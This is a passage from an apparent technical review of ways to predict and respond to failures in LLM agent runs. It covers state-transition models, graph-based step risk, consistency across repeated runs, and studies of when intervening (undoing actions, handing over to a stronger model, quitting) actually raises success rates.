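A third method, which Lin and colleagues include in their survey, treats a run as moves between a few states, some of which end it. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 20% chance of finishing at each step, a 10% chance of getting stuck and a 70% chance of staying on track. A stuck agent has a 20% chance of getting back on track, a 10% chance of failing for good and a 70% chance of staying stuck. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

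$$r_1=0.2+0.7r_1+0.1r_2,\qquad r_2=0.2r_1+0.7r_2,$$

which gives $r_1=0.86$ and $r_2=0.57$. Unlike a product of step confidences, this calculation allows for recovery, but it depends on choosing states that capture the agent's real situation.

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a network of linked steps. Its method, RUPA, links each step to the earlier ones it continues, repeats or responds to. A step's risk combines its own uncertainty with a weighted average of the risks of the steps it is linked to. If a payment step is linked to a doubtful lookup (risk 0.9, weight 0.8) and a routine greeting (risk 0.1, weight 0.2), the weighted average is 0.74, whereas a plain average would be 0.5.

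RUPA was tested on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA's research questions. With Qwen3.5-27B, its average AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.608 for TRACER, 0.595 for SAUP and 0.559 for entropy. With Gemma4-26B, it was 0.780, compared with 0.761 for SAUP. None of the five methods compared with RUPA uses only the run's length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of RUPA's performance comes from detecting long, repetitive runs.

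Ma and colleagues also report that RUPA detects failures earlier than the other methods. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, concludes, however, that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long runs. Both findings could be true, since RUPA could detect failures earlier than the other methods but still too late.

### Repeated runs as an ensemble

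Most ensemble tests on agents run the same model several times, as MATU did with multi-agent systems. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each. When an agent's runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its accuracy was 82–87%, compared with 41–65% when they followed four or more. Measures of this consistency detected failures with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

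*GraphACM* (2026) predicts success from how consistent an agent's actions are across ten runs of the same task. It was tested in a set of simulated phone apps, an online shop and ALFWorld. Its average AUROC across three models was 0.811, compared with 0.769 for stated confidence, which doesn't require repeated runs. A task counted as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded, so the score predicts whether the agent tends to succeed at a task more than whether a particular run will succeed. The score was least reliable in the shop, where failed runs could also be very consistent.

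*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) used five prompted copies of one model and analysed how their reasoning differed, instead of only counting votes. Its AUROC was 0.802, against 0.791 for the best alternative, but the copies answered questions without using tools.

Like semantic entropy, these methods miss an error that the model makes every time. The studies described earlier tested adapters, separately pretrained models and models from different developers on questions or ordinary text. It is an open question whether disagreement among such adapters or models would predict an agent's failures better than repeated runs do.

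Repetition also requires many more model calls. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps takes 500 calls instead of 50, and so does completing ten runs of that length. The larger obstacle is that an agent's actions can affect the outside world. Ten runs of the booking agent could change ten reservations, so repeating a run requires a simulation or a way to undo each action. Oh and colleagues consider repeated sampling infeasible for long interactive tasks. Stated confidence adds only a line of text per step, and using the step number requires no extra computation.

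### When stepping in helps

An operator who can predict that an agent will fail may still not know how to respond. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted agent failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's prompt. None of the three agents they tested improved with these interventions. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

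The cause is that an intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. If an agent fails at a rate $p$ without help, and intervention rescues a fraction $r$ of its failures but spoils a fraction $d$ of its successes, then

$$\text{change in success rate}=p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

Intervention is expected to raise the success rate only if $p>d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the agent's failure rate, $r$ is the share of failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successes it spoils. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The threshold is 82%, and the expected gain is about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 points. With the same values of $r$ and $d$, intervention would have lowered the success rate of an agent that failed half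 the time by 22 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make the decision separately at each point in a run. Their target is the *intervention advantage*,

$$A_i(h)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{intervention } i,h]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{continue},h],$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $U$ is the value of the outcome minus any costs. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1, and handing over to a stronger model costs 0.2. Two runs both have an 82% risk of failure, so continuing is worth −0.64 in each. If the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time in the first run, handing over is worth 0.6, an advantage of 1.24. If it would do no better than the agent in the second, handing over is worth −0.84, and the best choice is to quit, which is worth 0. A threshold on risk has to treat both runs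 alike.

To measure such advantages, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%. Better calibration didn't help, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In one test, it cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged.

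Changing what the monitor learned to predict made a much larger difference. With the same inputs and type of model, a monitor trained to predict failure lost an average of 0.513 in value compared with the best choice at each point, while one trained to predict the value of handing over lost 0.094. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a monitor trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over less often than one that acted on predicted failure (35% of runs compared with 48%) and had a higher success rate (45% compared with 37%).

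The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its work. As with the robot policies that Keller and colleagues tested, calling for help works only if the helper does better. Collecting the training data also requires an environment that developers can reset to the same point several times, which is possible in a simulated household but not after an agent has sent an email.
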